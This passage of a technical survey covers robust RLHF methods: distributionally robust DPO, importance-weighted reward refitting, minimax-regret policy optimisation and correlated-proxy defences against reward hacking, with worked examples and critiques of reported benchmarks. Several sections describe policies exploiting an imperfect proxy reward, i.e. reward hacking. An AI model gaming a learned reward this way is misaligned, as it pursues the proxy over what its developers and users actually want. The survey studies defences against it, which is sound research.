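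The average gain of 0.6 at ρ = 0.2 is about one standard error. Two standard models trained separately, both on data without one of the component datasets, also differed by 0.6. The reasoning gain of 4.6 points is about 1.9 standard errors, but it is the best result among several categories and radii. The drop of 2.5 points on Chat-Hard, at about 3.5 standard errors, is better established than either gain.

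Most of the reasoning gain comes from one mathematics subset. Accuracy there rose from 47.7%, slightly below chance, to 61.7% at ρ = 0.2, while the programming subsets changed little. With the larger Mistral-7B-Instruct, the RewardBench average fell from 79.3 to 78.8 at ρ = 0.2 and to 69.1 at ρ = 0.4. The Gemma models did little or no better on two other test sets at ρ = 0.2, where accuracy went from 83.3% to 82.4% on HHH Alignment and from 72.7% to 72.9% on MT-Bench. All these figures come from single runs.

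Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse at large radii to demanding robustness against too many shifts. A more specific cause may be that the weighting scheme lets a few comparisons dominate each gradient step when the radius is large. These are the comparisons the model most confidently ranks wrongly, so they are more likely to have noisy labels. The large standard errors also suggest that training became unstable rather than failing every time. Two separately reported runs scored 74.6 at ρ = 0.4 and 73.4 at ρ = 1.0. With χ² sets, single-run scores rose from 73.0 to 74.5 at a radius of 0.2 but fell to 56.5 at 0.4, so a small radius was again safer.

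### Wasserstein and KL robust preference optimisation

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to DPO, replacing the average loss with its worst case over a Wasserstein or KL set. The goal is to protect against changes in what people prefer, so the method deliberately lets the adversary change the labels.

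They approximate the Wasserstein problem by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

average loss + ρ · √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

The penalty discourages policies whose loss changes sharply when a comparison changes slightly. In the four-loss example, the penalised loss is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.41 ≈ 0.60, close to the exact value. The approximation is accurate when the radius shrinks like 1/√n. For KL sets, the method uses the exponential weights described above, with the temperature τ tuned.

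In one experiment they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it with rewards that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO got worse as the reward shifted, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable. They also trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on standard benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version scored up to 0.75 on instruction following, against 0.62 for DPO, and up to 0.24 on mathematics, against 0.03. It did worse on multi-step reasoning, scoring at most 0.36 against 0.44.

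The mathematics comparison probably overstates the benefit of robustness. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower on mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests DPO damaged an ability the larger model already had. The robust version of DPO may have led to a higher score partly because it changed the model less.

### How fast the robust estimates converge

For log-linear policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the estimated parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The error in ordinary DPO depends on the gradient of the average loss, which has a simple form. The robust proof instead bounds the error in the loss, then uses strong convexity to bound the squared parameter error. Taking the square root of that bound gives the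 slower rate.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, recover the faster rate with a method called DRO-REBEL. It takes the reward function as given and makes the policy update robust. The policy generates two responses to each prompt, and the update fits

(1/η) · [log(π(y₁)/π_t(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_t(y₂))] to r(y₁) − r(y₂)

by least squares, where π_t is the current policy and η the step size. The adversary then chooses the worst distribution of these regression examples.

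| Method | Uncertainty set | Parameter error, ignoring logarithms | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | √(d/n) | 4 times |
| Robust DPO | Wasserstein or KL | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| DRO-REBEL, basic proof | Wasserstein, KL or χ² | (d/n)^(1/4) | 16 times |
| DRO-REBEL, refined proof | same, with further regularity conditions | √(d/n) | 4 times |

The refined proof studies the gradient of the robust loss at its minimum, so it does not first have to bound the error in the estimated loss. Sahu and Wells report that the same technique gives the faster rate for robust DPO. They also identify a gap in the earlier proof, which shows that the estimated loss is accurate at any one fixed parameter vector and then applies this result to the fitted vector, which depends on the data. This step needs a bound that holds for all parameter vectors at once, which Sahu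 and Wells supply.

The robust DPO rate depends on the number of features d through a coverage constant λ, although d does not appear in it explicitly. The bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/λ, and λ cannot exceed 4/d because each feature vector has length at most 1. With 4,096 features, λ is below 0.001.

Both papers assume that every distribution in the uncertainty set covers every feature direction. This is a strong requirement even for small sets. In the opening example, response C appears in 4 of 104 comparisons, and a KL adversary can remove all four with a radius of 0.04. If one feature direction appears only in those comparisons, λ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

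DRO-REBEL's squared loss also avoids the exponential curvature factor of the Bradley–Terry model, although its bound for KL sets contains a different exponential factor. If the given reward was fitted to human comparisons, the curvature factor still affects that earlier step. All the robust rates in the table are for the distance to the robust optimum, which can differ from the true parameters. In the single-pair example with ρ = 0.2, more data would bring the estimated reward difference closer to 0.76, not to the true value of 2.

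### Shift that the policy causes

DRO guards against shifts that the developer cannot predict. But the developer causes the shift in responses during training and can measure it, because the probabilities of each response under the old and new policies are both available. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this to refit the reward model to the current policy π without new labels. They multiply the loss of each comparison by the importance weight

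w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π_ref(y⁺ | x) · π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

If both responses came from the reference policy, the weighted average loss has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on pairs from π. When the reward model class contains the true reward, equal weights lead to the right answer with enough data, and weighting only adds noise. Weighting is useful when the reward model cannot be accurate everywhere and must be accurate on the responses the policy now produces.

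The earlier example, in which the learned reward is linear in length, illustrates the method. The longest response, C, is worth nothing, and the shorter response A is the best. This time the reference policy independently generates both responses in each comparison, so a few comparisons are between A and C. With unlimited data, ordinary fitting produces a reward that rises by 0.60 per hundred words. A policy trained on this reward with β = 0.3 gives response C 67% of the time, and its expected true reward is 0.29, less than the reference policy's 0.48.

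Importance weighting multiplies the comparisons of A with C by about 20 and those of A with B by 0.05. A usually beats the longer response C, so the slope turns negative, to −0.35. Training continues from the current policy, with the KL penalty measured from that policy, and the true reward rises to 0.60. A second correction gives a slope of only 0.01, so the policy barely changes further, although always answering A would give a true reward of 1. Ordinary training with β = 0.8 would also have reached 0.60, but the developer could not have known which penalty to choose.

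In this example the weighted fit is about as noisy as an unweighted fit to 5% of the comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the weighted reward model on pairs from the current policy exceeds the best in its class by at most

4W · (Rademacher complexity) + W · C_ℓ · √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

W is the largest weight, C_ℓ is the largest loss, and the Rademacher complexity measures how well the reward class can fit random noise. Like Theorem 1 of Mandal and colleagues, this result concerns the reward model's loss, not the policy's regret. W can also be enormous. In the earlier example, where 200 tokens each become 10% more likely, the weight is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ because it is the product of the ratios for both responses.

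### Whether the weights explain the gains

Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights in a small test with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of reward fitting and policy training came close to the best policy.

For language models, they flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ into about 1.04. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the reward model, moved the KL reference to the current policy, and reset the network that PPO uses to predict rewards. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. On Reddit summaries, with 1-billion-parameter models and three random seeds, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% ± 2.7 for PPO to 73.6% ± 1.7 after three rounds (± standard deviation). A 6.9-billion-parameter model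 improved from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The full procedure clearly works better than ordinary PPO in these tests, but the weights may contribute little. The team tested some of the changes separately, with one seed each:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0% |
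| PPO with the new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone gave about two-thirds of the full gain. This change also weakens the overall penalty, but lowering β alone did not make PPO perform as well as the full method. In another experiment, varying the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect on the win rate. Separating the effect of the weights from that of refitting would require a comparison with a reward model refitted using equal weights.

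## Worst-case value and worst-case regret in the policy step

However carefully a developer trains a reward model, some error remains. Suppose the developer has a learned reward r̂ and a set U of rewards that could plausibly be the true one. The pessimistic methods described so far choose the policy with the highest worst-case value:

max over π of min over r in U of E_π[r].

The developer could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

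min over π of max over r in U of ( max over π′ of E_π′[r] − E_π[r] ).

The inner maximum compares π with the best policy for the same reward r. A reward under which every policy does equally badly lowers the worst-case value but adds nothing to the regret.

### The two criteria on one pair of responses

Suppose a prompt has two responses with learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the absolute errors in the two rewards add up to at most δ = 0.5 (an ℓ₁ error budget).

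| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| always the first response | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| first 70%, second 30% | 0.59 | **0.21** |
| even split | **0.65** | 0.35 |

To minimise value, an adversary subtracts 0.5 from the reward of the response that the policy gives most often. An even split between the two responses minimises this loss. To maximise regret, the adversary adds 0.5 to the reward of a response that the policy gives too rarely. If the policy always gives the first response, the adversary can raise the second's reward to 1.3, which causes a regret of 0.30. With a 70/30 split, raising either reward causes a regret of 0.21.

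The budget δ also affects the policy differently under the two criteria. If δ is below 0.2, the gap between the learned rewards, both criteria give a policy that always picks the first response. Just above 0.2, the policy under the value criterion jumps to an even split. Under the regret criterion, the second response's share is ½ − 0.1/δ, which rises gradually from zero.

Which split earns more depends on which plausible reward is the true one. If the learned rewards are correct, the 70/30 split earns 0.94 and the even split earns 0.90. If the true rewards are 0.8 and 1.0, the 70/30 split earns 0.86 and the even split still earns 0.90.

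Regret has one clear advantage over value for rewards learned from comparisons. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves regret unchanged, so the regret criterion needs no zero point. The earlier methods subtract a baseline policy's reward to set the zero point that the value criterion requires.

### Uncertain rewards before language models

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, studied a learner that watches an expert act but never observes the reward, which is a combination of known features with unknown weights. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert. This is the value criterion with the expert as the baseline. They solve the game with multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for repeated games, and the resulting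 policy is nearly as good as the expert's and can be substantially better.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) applied minimax regret to sequential decisions where the user can only bound the reward of each action in each state. They argue that worst-case value is too conservative a criterion. Under minimax regret, a reward function counts against a policy only if another policy would do better under it.

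Worst-case regret is harder to compute than worst-case value, which a planner can work out one step at a time. Doing the same for regret would let the adversary use a different reward at each step, which gives it too much power. Regan and Boutilier instead keep a list of pairs, each with a reward and a rival policy. They find the policy with the least regret against the list, search for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list and repeat. The search takes a lot of computation because it needs an integer variable for every combination of state and action.

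Asking the user yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain reward is at least b, also shrinks the reward set. Worst-case regret guides the choice of question, so the user does not have to specify rewards that hardly affect the decision.

### Worst-case regret for language models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) brings minimax regret to RLHF with a method called distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO). Since users differ in their preferences, the uncertainty set contains distributions over reward functions, all within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward at every prompt. A policy's average reward depends only on the mean of such a distribution, so with the distance the algorithm uses, the set reduces to all mean rewards whose absolute errors add up to at most δ over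 the responses to each prompt.

Each prompt has its own error budget, and in the theory the policy's probabilities can be chosen separately for each prompt. The overall worst-case regret is then the average of the worst-case regrets at the individual prompts, so each prompt can be solved separately. A neural policy shares parameters across prompts and can only approximate this solution. The drawback of separate budgets is that the errors can reach their limit at every prompt at once.

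For one prompt with responses 1 to n, the worst-case regret of a policy is

max over i of [ r̂ᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ) ] − Σⱼ πⱼr̂ⱼ.

If a rival policy always gives response i, adding δ to that response's reward raises the rival's value by δ and the policy's value by δπᵢ, so regret grows by δ(1 − πᵢ). No other change within the budget raises regret against this rival by more, and the rival that maximises regret always gives a single response. The worst-case value under the same set is Σⱼ πⱼr̂ⱼ − δ · max over j of πⱼ.

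The policy with the smallest worst-case regret has a simple form. Number the responses from the highest learned reward to the lowest. Every response except the first receives probability

πᵢ = max(r̂ᵢ − t, 0)/δ,

and the first receives the rest. The threshold t is the lowest level that meets two conditions:

- the amounts by which learned rewards exceed t add up to at most δ;
- for the responses above t, the gaps r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ add up to at most δ.

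In the two-response example, t is 0.65, so the second response receives 0.15/0.5 = 30%. A larger budget lowers the threshold and includes more responses, which Wang and colleagues compare to filling a container with water.

The policy that minimises worst-case regret may not hedge at all when there are many good alternatives. Suppose one response has a learned reward of 1.0, nine have 0.9, and δ is 0.5. The nine gaps add up to 0.9, which is more than δ, so the policy always gives the best response. Giving all nine alternatives some probability would increase the worst-case regret. The value criterion, by contrast, spreads the probability evenly over all ten responses.

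Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, their policy earns at least as much true reward as the policy that maximises worst-case value. But in that case, always giving the top-ranked response is at least as good as either policy, so the theorem does not show that hedging helps.

### From the formula to a reward bonus

A developer cannot list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a reward bonus for sampled responses. The gradient of the robust objective equals the ordinary policy gradient after adding δ to the reward of the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. In the two-response example, the second response gets the bonus when the first has a probability above 70%, and the first gets it when its own probability is below 70%, so training moves towards the 70/30 split.

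With a language model, the response that should get the bonus may not be in the sample. The main version of the algorithm therefore shares the bonus among responses in proportion to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ) and estimates the shares by importance sampling. Lowering the temperature τ brings this objective closer to the exact one but makes the estimate noisier. The two objectives can differ by up to τ · log n, where n is the number of possible responses. For responses of 128 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and τ = 2, this bound is about 3,000, which is too loose to be useful for rewards of a few points.

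The probability of a whole response is also tiny, so the algorithm rescales the probabilities to sum to one within each group of 16 samples, and rescales the budget to match. This works if the samples are about equally likely. But suppose one sample is a million times less likely than each of the others, and all have the same reward. With a rescaled budget of 40 and τ = 2, the formula gives bonuses that add up to about 0.0002 instead of 40. Responses of up to 128 tokens can easily differ this much in probability, so the shared bonus may often have little effect.

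### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset. The proxy reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, with 184 million parameters, and a separate DeBERTa-v3-large model supplied the gold reward. After fine-tuning on gold-labelled comparisons, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds. The baselines included PPO and GRPO, which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

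The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, as an improvement over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, shared bonus, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Standard DRO (worst-case value) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

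Four other defences, including two that combine several reward models, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods ended with similar results.

The lead of 0.16 over GRPO is promising, but the comparison favours DRRO in several ways. The same gold model was used to tune DRRO, with 20 combinations of budget and temperature for the winning version, and then to measure the results. None of the methods used a KL penalty, so the benchmark leaves out the most common defence against overoptimisation. The paper shows variation between seeds only as bands around the curves, which makes it hard to judge a gap of this size.

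The version that gives the whole bonus to one response is closest to the exact formula, yet it did worse than both PPO and GRPO, possibly because its bonus is too large. If the 16 samples are equally likely, the one with the highest learned reward receives an extra 40 points, far more than the usual differences in reward. The policy then mostly learns to imitate the best of 16 and does little hedging.

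### When the data cover some responses better than others

The large gap between DRRO and standard DRO does not show that regret is the better criterion in general, because both methods used an ℓ₁ budget, which treats all responses to a prompt as equally uncertain. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead gives each response its own error radius κ, which is larger for responses that annotators have rarely compared. The paper proves that, under the Bradley–Terry model, all the true rewards lie within κ of their estimates r̂ with high probability. The worst-case reward is then r̂ − κ for every policy.

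With limits like these, the value criterion can work much better than the regret criterion. In the opening example, the ranges within two standard errors of the estimates are 0.54 to 1.44 for A and −1.21 to 3.41 for C, with B fixed at zero. The policy with the best worst-case value always answers A. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret answers C 52% of the time and A the rest of the time, because C might be far better than A. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for C, so the first policy earns 1 and the second earns 0.48 on average.

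Wang and colleagues' regret bounds show the same difference. The value criterion again needs the data to cover only the best policy, but the regret criterion needs coverage of every policy that is best under some plausible reward. If C might be best, the coverage factor in this example is 50 instead of about 2.1. Wang and colleagues point out that the factor can be small when the plausible policies resemble each other, but here a policy that answers A has nothing in common with one that answers C.

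### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) keeps the value criterion and defines the uncertainty set as every reward whose correlation with the proxy p equals a chosen number c on data from the reference policy. These rewards also have a fixed mean and standard deviation, here 0 and 1, and the proxy is normalised in the same way.

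Every reward in the set has the form c·p + √(1 − c²)·e, where e also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with p. The adversary chooses e. Its best choice is lowest where the policy has raised probabilities most, apart from the part of the increase that p explains. For a policy π, define

u = π/π_ref − 1 − E_π[p] · p and s = √(C(π) − 1 − E_π[p]²),

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient and s is the standard deviation of u under the reference policy. The worst reward is c·p − √(1 − c²) · u/s, and the policy's worst-case value is

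c · E_π[p] − √(1 − c²) · s.

For decisions with several steps, visit frequencies take the place of response probabilities.

In the opening example, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, but maximising it earns no true reward. With c = 0.95, always answering C has a worst-case value of −0.96, and always answering A has a worst-case value of 0.85. The best policy answers A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, and earns a true reward of 0.96. This policy is best for any positive c up to 0.999, so the developer would not need to know the correlation accurately here.

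The method builds on occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025. ORPO maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √(C(π) − 1), so it penalises even changes that p fully explains. As c falls, Liu, Sun and Zheng's penalty grows without limit relative to the proxy reward, whereas ORPO's multiple never exceeds the proxy's standard deviation.

A linear variant restricts the rewards to combinations of known features with non-negative weights. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy neglects. The closed-form version transforms the features so that they no longer overlap, and requires non-negative weights on the transformed features. This restriction differs from the original one unless the original features already did not overlap.

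The team compared the methods in four simulated control tasks and one RLHF task, with five seeds each. In the RLHF task, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter model and the "true" reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives rewards in standard deviations above the reference policy's average.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min |
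|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max–min policies had better worst cases throughout, but lower true reward in three of the five tasks, including RLHF. The linear variant did well on true reward in the two tasks where it was tested, scoring 16.5 in Traffic and 3.7 in Pandemic. Some of the worst-case improvement comes from estimating the ratio π/π_ref more accurately. That change alone raised ORPO's worst case in Glucose from −27.5 to −8.8.

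The worst-case figures also show that training did not solve the max–min problem. The reference policy has a worst-case value of exactly zero, because it has no shift to penalise. Every trained policy in the table is below zero, so by this criterion the developer would have done better not to train. Liu, Sun and Zheng's main theorem uses the worst-case value as a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy, so a negative value does not guarantee any improvement.

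### Who sets the budget

The theorems treat the size of the uncertainty set as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. Wang and colleagues propose scoring a small sample of responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and using the differences to set a starting budget. The budget then grows in proportion to the KL divergence from the reference policy. They justify this with an inequality that holds for any λ > 0:

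E_π|error| ≤ (1/λ) · ( KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ|error|)] ).

The inequality limits the average error on the policy's own responses, but the budget δ limits the sum of the errors over all possible responses, which is far larger. A rescaled budget of 40 for 16 samples corresponds to an average error of 2.5 for every possible response. If the exact solution with that budget gave some probability to every response, a response scoring 5 points above average would be only three times as likely as under uniform random text. The budget in the experiments is therefore a tuned setting, and the theory does little to determine its value.

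Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of c and kept the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case value for that same c. If training were exact, they would always have picked the largest c they tried, because a larger c raises the worst-case value of any policy with an above-average proxy reward. They actually picked values between 0.3 and 0.9, probably because training was imperfect. The choice mattered a lot in Traffic, where the reference policy's unnormalised true reward was −1,004. The max–min policy scored −750 at c = 0.3 and −733 at c = 0.4, but −1,034 at c = 0.5 and −1,337 at c = 0.9.

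They also suggest measuring the true reward on a sample and using the lower end of a confidence interval for c. With 100 measurements and an estimated correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. If c is set too low, the lower bound still holds for a policy with an above-average proxy reward, but setting c too high can make the bound false. This approach requires numerical scores, which ordinary comparisons do not provide. They also propose minimising the largest regret over all plausible values of c.

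If the true reward lies outside the set, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the set. With an ℓ₁ budget, regret can exceed its worst-case value by at most the amount by which the total error exceeds the budget. Suppose the true rewards in the two-response example are 1.0 and 2.0. The total error is then 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the 70/30 split has a regret of 0.70 instead of at most 0.21. With a correlation set, the guarantee disappears if the policy gives responses that the reference policy never gives, because the correlation places no limit on their rewards.

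## When the reward class does not contain the true reward

When the reward class F does not contain the true reward r*, the loss in policy performance depends on where the approximation error falls and how far the policy moves towards those regions.

### Average and worst-case approximation error

The approximation error of a class is the error of its best member, and "best" can mean two things:

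ε_avg = min over r in F of √(E_data[(r − r*)²]),

ε_max = min over r in F of the largest |r(x, y) − r*(x, y)| over all prompts and responses.

The average form weights each response by its frequency in the data, so it never exceeds the worst-case form. The earlier example of a reward that is linear in length, with a constant added, shows how the two differ.

| Response | Share of data | True reward | Best average fit | Best worst-case fit |
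|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (200 words) | 48% | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| B (100 words) | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C (400 words) | 2% | 0 | 1.95 | 0.5 |

Here ε_avg is 0.34 and ε_max is 0.5. The best average fit has the smaller error on the data, but a policy that maximises it always answers C, where its error is 1.95.

With the worst-case fit, the estimated value of every policy is within 0.5 of its true value, so regret is at most 2ε_max = 1. That guarantee is useless here because the fitted reward is flat and does not rank the responses. A developer also cannot compute the worst-case fit without knowing the true reward of every response, whereas ordinary least squares on ratings approaches the average fit.

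### Small uniform errors and the factor of √d

A small ε_max may not be enough to find a good response. Suppose one of k responses has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Each response has a unit feature vector in d dimensions, and the vectors are nearly orthogonal, with pairwise inner products of at most ε_max in absolute value. If the weight vector equals the features of the good response, the linear reward is 1 for that response and within ε_max of 0 for all others. The class therefore fits the true reward closely, but each zero the learner observes rules out only one response, so the learner must check (k + 1)/2 responses on average.

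*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) introduced this argument for sequences of H binary choices. The learner knows the effect of every choice and lacks only the reward, much as in text generation. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapted the argument to single decisions. A set of k nearly orthogonal vectors exists for k up to about exp(d · ε_max²/8). With 4,096 features, that limit is about 167 responses if ε_max is 0.1 and about 780 million if it is 0.2.

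More generally, for some features, finding a response within δ of the best takes at least

½ · exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε_max/δ)² )

queries. If δ is a tenth of ε_max · √d, this is about 134,000, and it grows very quickly as δ shrinks further.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that a learner can reach any δ above 2ε_max(1 + √(2d)) with at most 4d · log log d + 16 queries. The learner measures the rewards of a few well-chosen responses, fits a linear reward by least squares and picks the response with the highest fitted reward. At a response with features b, the misfit at the measured responses shifts the prediction by at most ε_max · √(bᵀG⁻¹b), where G is the covariance matrix of the measured features. The square root is the same kind of width that appears in the penalty of the pessimistic MLE. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a good choice of measurements keeps the squared width at or below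 d for every response, and allowing 2d keeps the number of measured responses small. With 4,096 features, the method needs at most about 35,000 queries, and it guarantees a response within 1 of the best only if ε_max is below 0.0055.

The factor of √d arises because the learner must find a nearly best response among a very large number. If it only has to predict well on average over the distribution its data came from, the mean squared error is of order d/n + ε_max², so the approximation error is not multiplied by d. The difficulty also depends on the features. When only one response is good, random feature vectors make the problem hard with high probability, but it need not be hard when the reward varies smoothly with informative features. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) notes that the same features can be good enough for one accuracy target and not for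 another.

In these results the learner observes numerical rewards, but the problem is no easier if it observes comparisons instead. A learner that can look up two rewards can simulate a Bradley–Terry comparison between them, so m comparisons give no more information than 2m reward lookups.

### A lower bound for every learner

In RLHF the learner often cannot choose its queries, and the class need not be linear. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a lower bound for this setting. The learner receives n ratings between 0 and R of responses from the reference policy. For every learner, some true reward in a specified family makes its expected regret at least

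(1/48) · ( √C · ε_avg + R · √(C · log₂|F| / n) ).

C is an upper bound on the coverage coefficient of the best policy. The theorem holds for any C ≥ 2, ε_avg ≤ R/√(32C) and n ≥ C · log₂|F|. With probability at least 1/8, regret is at least half this amount. The learner may output any policy, including one that no reward in F would produce, and may be given everything about the problem except which reward in the family is true.

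Every prompt in the family has two responses, and the reference policy writes the second with probability 1/C. The first response always has reward R/2. The second is slightly better or slightly worse, independently at each prompt. On half of the prompt distribution, the class contains a reward for every combination of better and worse, which produces the statistical term. On the other half, every reward in the class scores the two responses equally, which produces the approximation term.

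With R = 1, C = 8, ε_avg = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the construction has 1,075 prompts where the class cannot represent the true reward. At each of them, the second response has a true reward of either 0.7 or 0.3, and the learner sees on average 0.6 ratings of it, each 0 or 1, which is too few to tell which value is right. The proof gives a regret of at least 0.025 from these prompts alone, compared with 0.05 for random guessing.

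If the number of ratings per prompt is limited, fitting ratings by least squares and then choosing a policy pessimistically has an upper bound with the same two terms, up to constants. So neither term can be improved in general. But setting the pessimistic penalty requires an upper bound on the approximation error, which is usually unknown.

The number of prompts that F cannot fit grows with n, so the theorem describes a different problem at each n, not one fixed problem that stays hard as data accumulates. If the 1,075 prompts were held fixed as n grew, a learner that could use rewards outside F would eventually identify the better response at each, but a learner confined to F never would.

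Poor coverage amplifies the average error ε_avg, but not necessarily the worst-case error ε_max. In this family ε_max equals √(2C) · ε_avg, or 0.2 in the example, so the first term of the bound is of the same order as ε_max. Lee and colleagues point to a regression method by Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) that prevents poor coverage from amplifying ε_max.

### Errors that depend only on the prompt

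Some misspecification is harmless if the developer fits the right quantity. Suppose the true reward is

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b(x),

where f* belongs to the class and b does not. For example, annotators may rate all answers to easy questions higher. The term b(x) never affects which response is best, and it cancels in reward differences.

Lee and colleagues compare two ways of using ratings. Score regression fits r(x, y) to each rating. Difference regression fits r(x, y) − r(x, y′) to the difference between two ratings for the same prompt.

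In one example, two prompts are equally common. The first response is better than the second by 0.125 at both prompts, but both responses are rated 0.75 higher at the easy prompt than at the hard one. The reference policy writes the first response 25% of the time at the easy prompt and 75% of the time at the hard one, so the first response has an average rating of 0.31, against 0.56 for the second. The class contains two rewards, both of which ignore the prompt. One is f*, which has the correct difference between the responses, and the other assigns each response its average rating. The averages have a lower mean squared error than f* (0.11 against 0.28), so score regression favours them and ranks the responses wrongly. With 100 sampled prompts, this happens more than 99.9% of the time and causes a regret of 0.125. Difference regression selects f* as soon as one sampled prompt has ratings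 of both responses.

Bradley–Terry fitting also uses only differences, so it has this protection. The danger arises when the data are numerical ratings or scores from a program. Differencing does not, however, remove errors that depend on the response. In the length example, both methods give a slope of 0.60 per hundred words and rank C first.

### Why neither regression method dominates

For finite classes, Lee and colleagues' error bound for score regression includes a term equal to twice the squared approximation error, while the bound for difference regression has no such term. For linear classes, difference regression involves a trade-off because subtracting ratings can discard useful information.

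Suppose one prompt has two responses with a single feature, equal to 1 for the first response and 2 for the second. The reference policy writes the second only 1% of the time. If the reward is exactly a weight times the feature, every rating helps estimate the weight, which equals the reward gap between the responses. A difference between two ratings is informative only if the pair includes both responses, as about 2% of pairs do. With 1,000 ratings whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error in the estimated gap is 0.016 for score regression and 0.16 for difference regression.

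Adding 0.2 to all the ratings raises the error of score regression to about 0.20, where it stays even with more data, while difference regression is unaffected. An intercept in the reward class would absorb a single offset like this, but not offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

Lee and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight rated responses per prompt, where the reference policy rarely produced the most informative pairs. Score regression had 0.004 less regret with no offset, but 0.019 more with offsets of root-mean-square size 0.5.

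Lee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to the frozen features of a 3-billion-parameter language model, using scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses for each of 800 training prompts, difference regression had lower regret for all three. At 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The advantage was less clear with only a few responses per prompt, which is all that most human datasets have. They leave open whether the same trade-off appears with Bradley–Terry comparisons.

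### KL regularisation when errors are bounded

In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives a noisy numerical reward in each round. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows ε_max. It fits a reward by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty plus ε_max, and samples from the KL-regularised policy for the result. Their stated bound on total penalised regret over T rounds is of order

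(1/β) · [ D · log(|F|T/δ) + T · ε_max² ].

D is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new data can contradict earlier inferences. When ε_max = 0, the bound grows only as log T, as in Wu and colleagues' result for a correct class.

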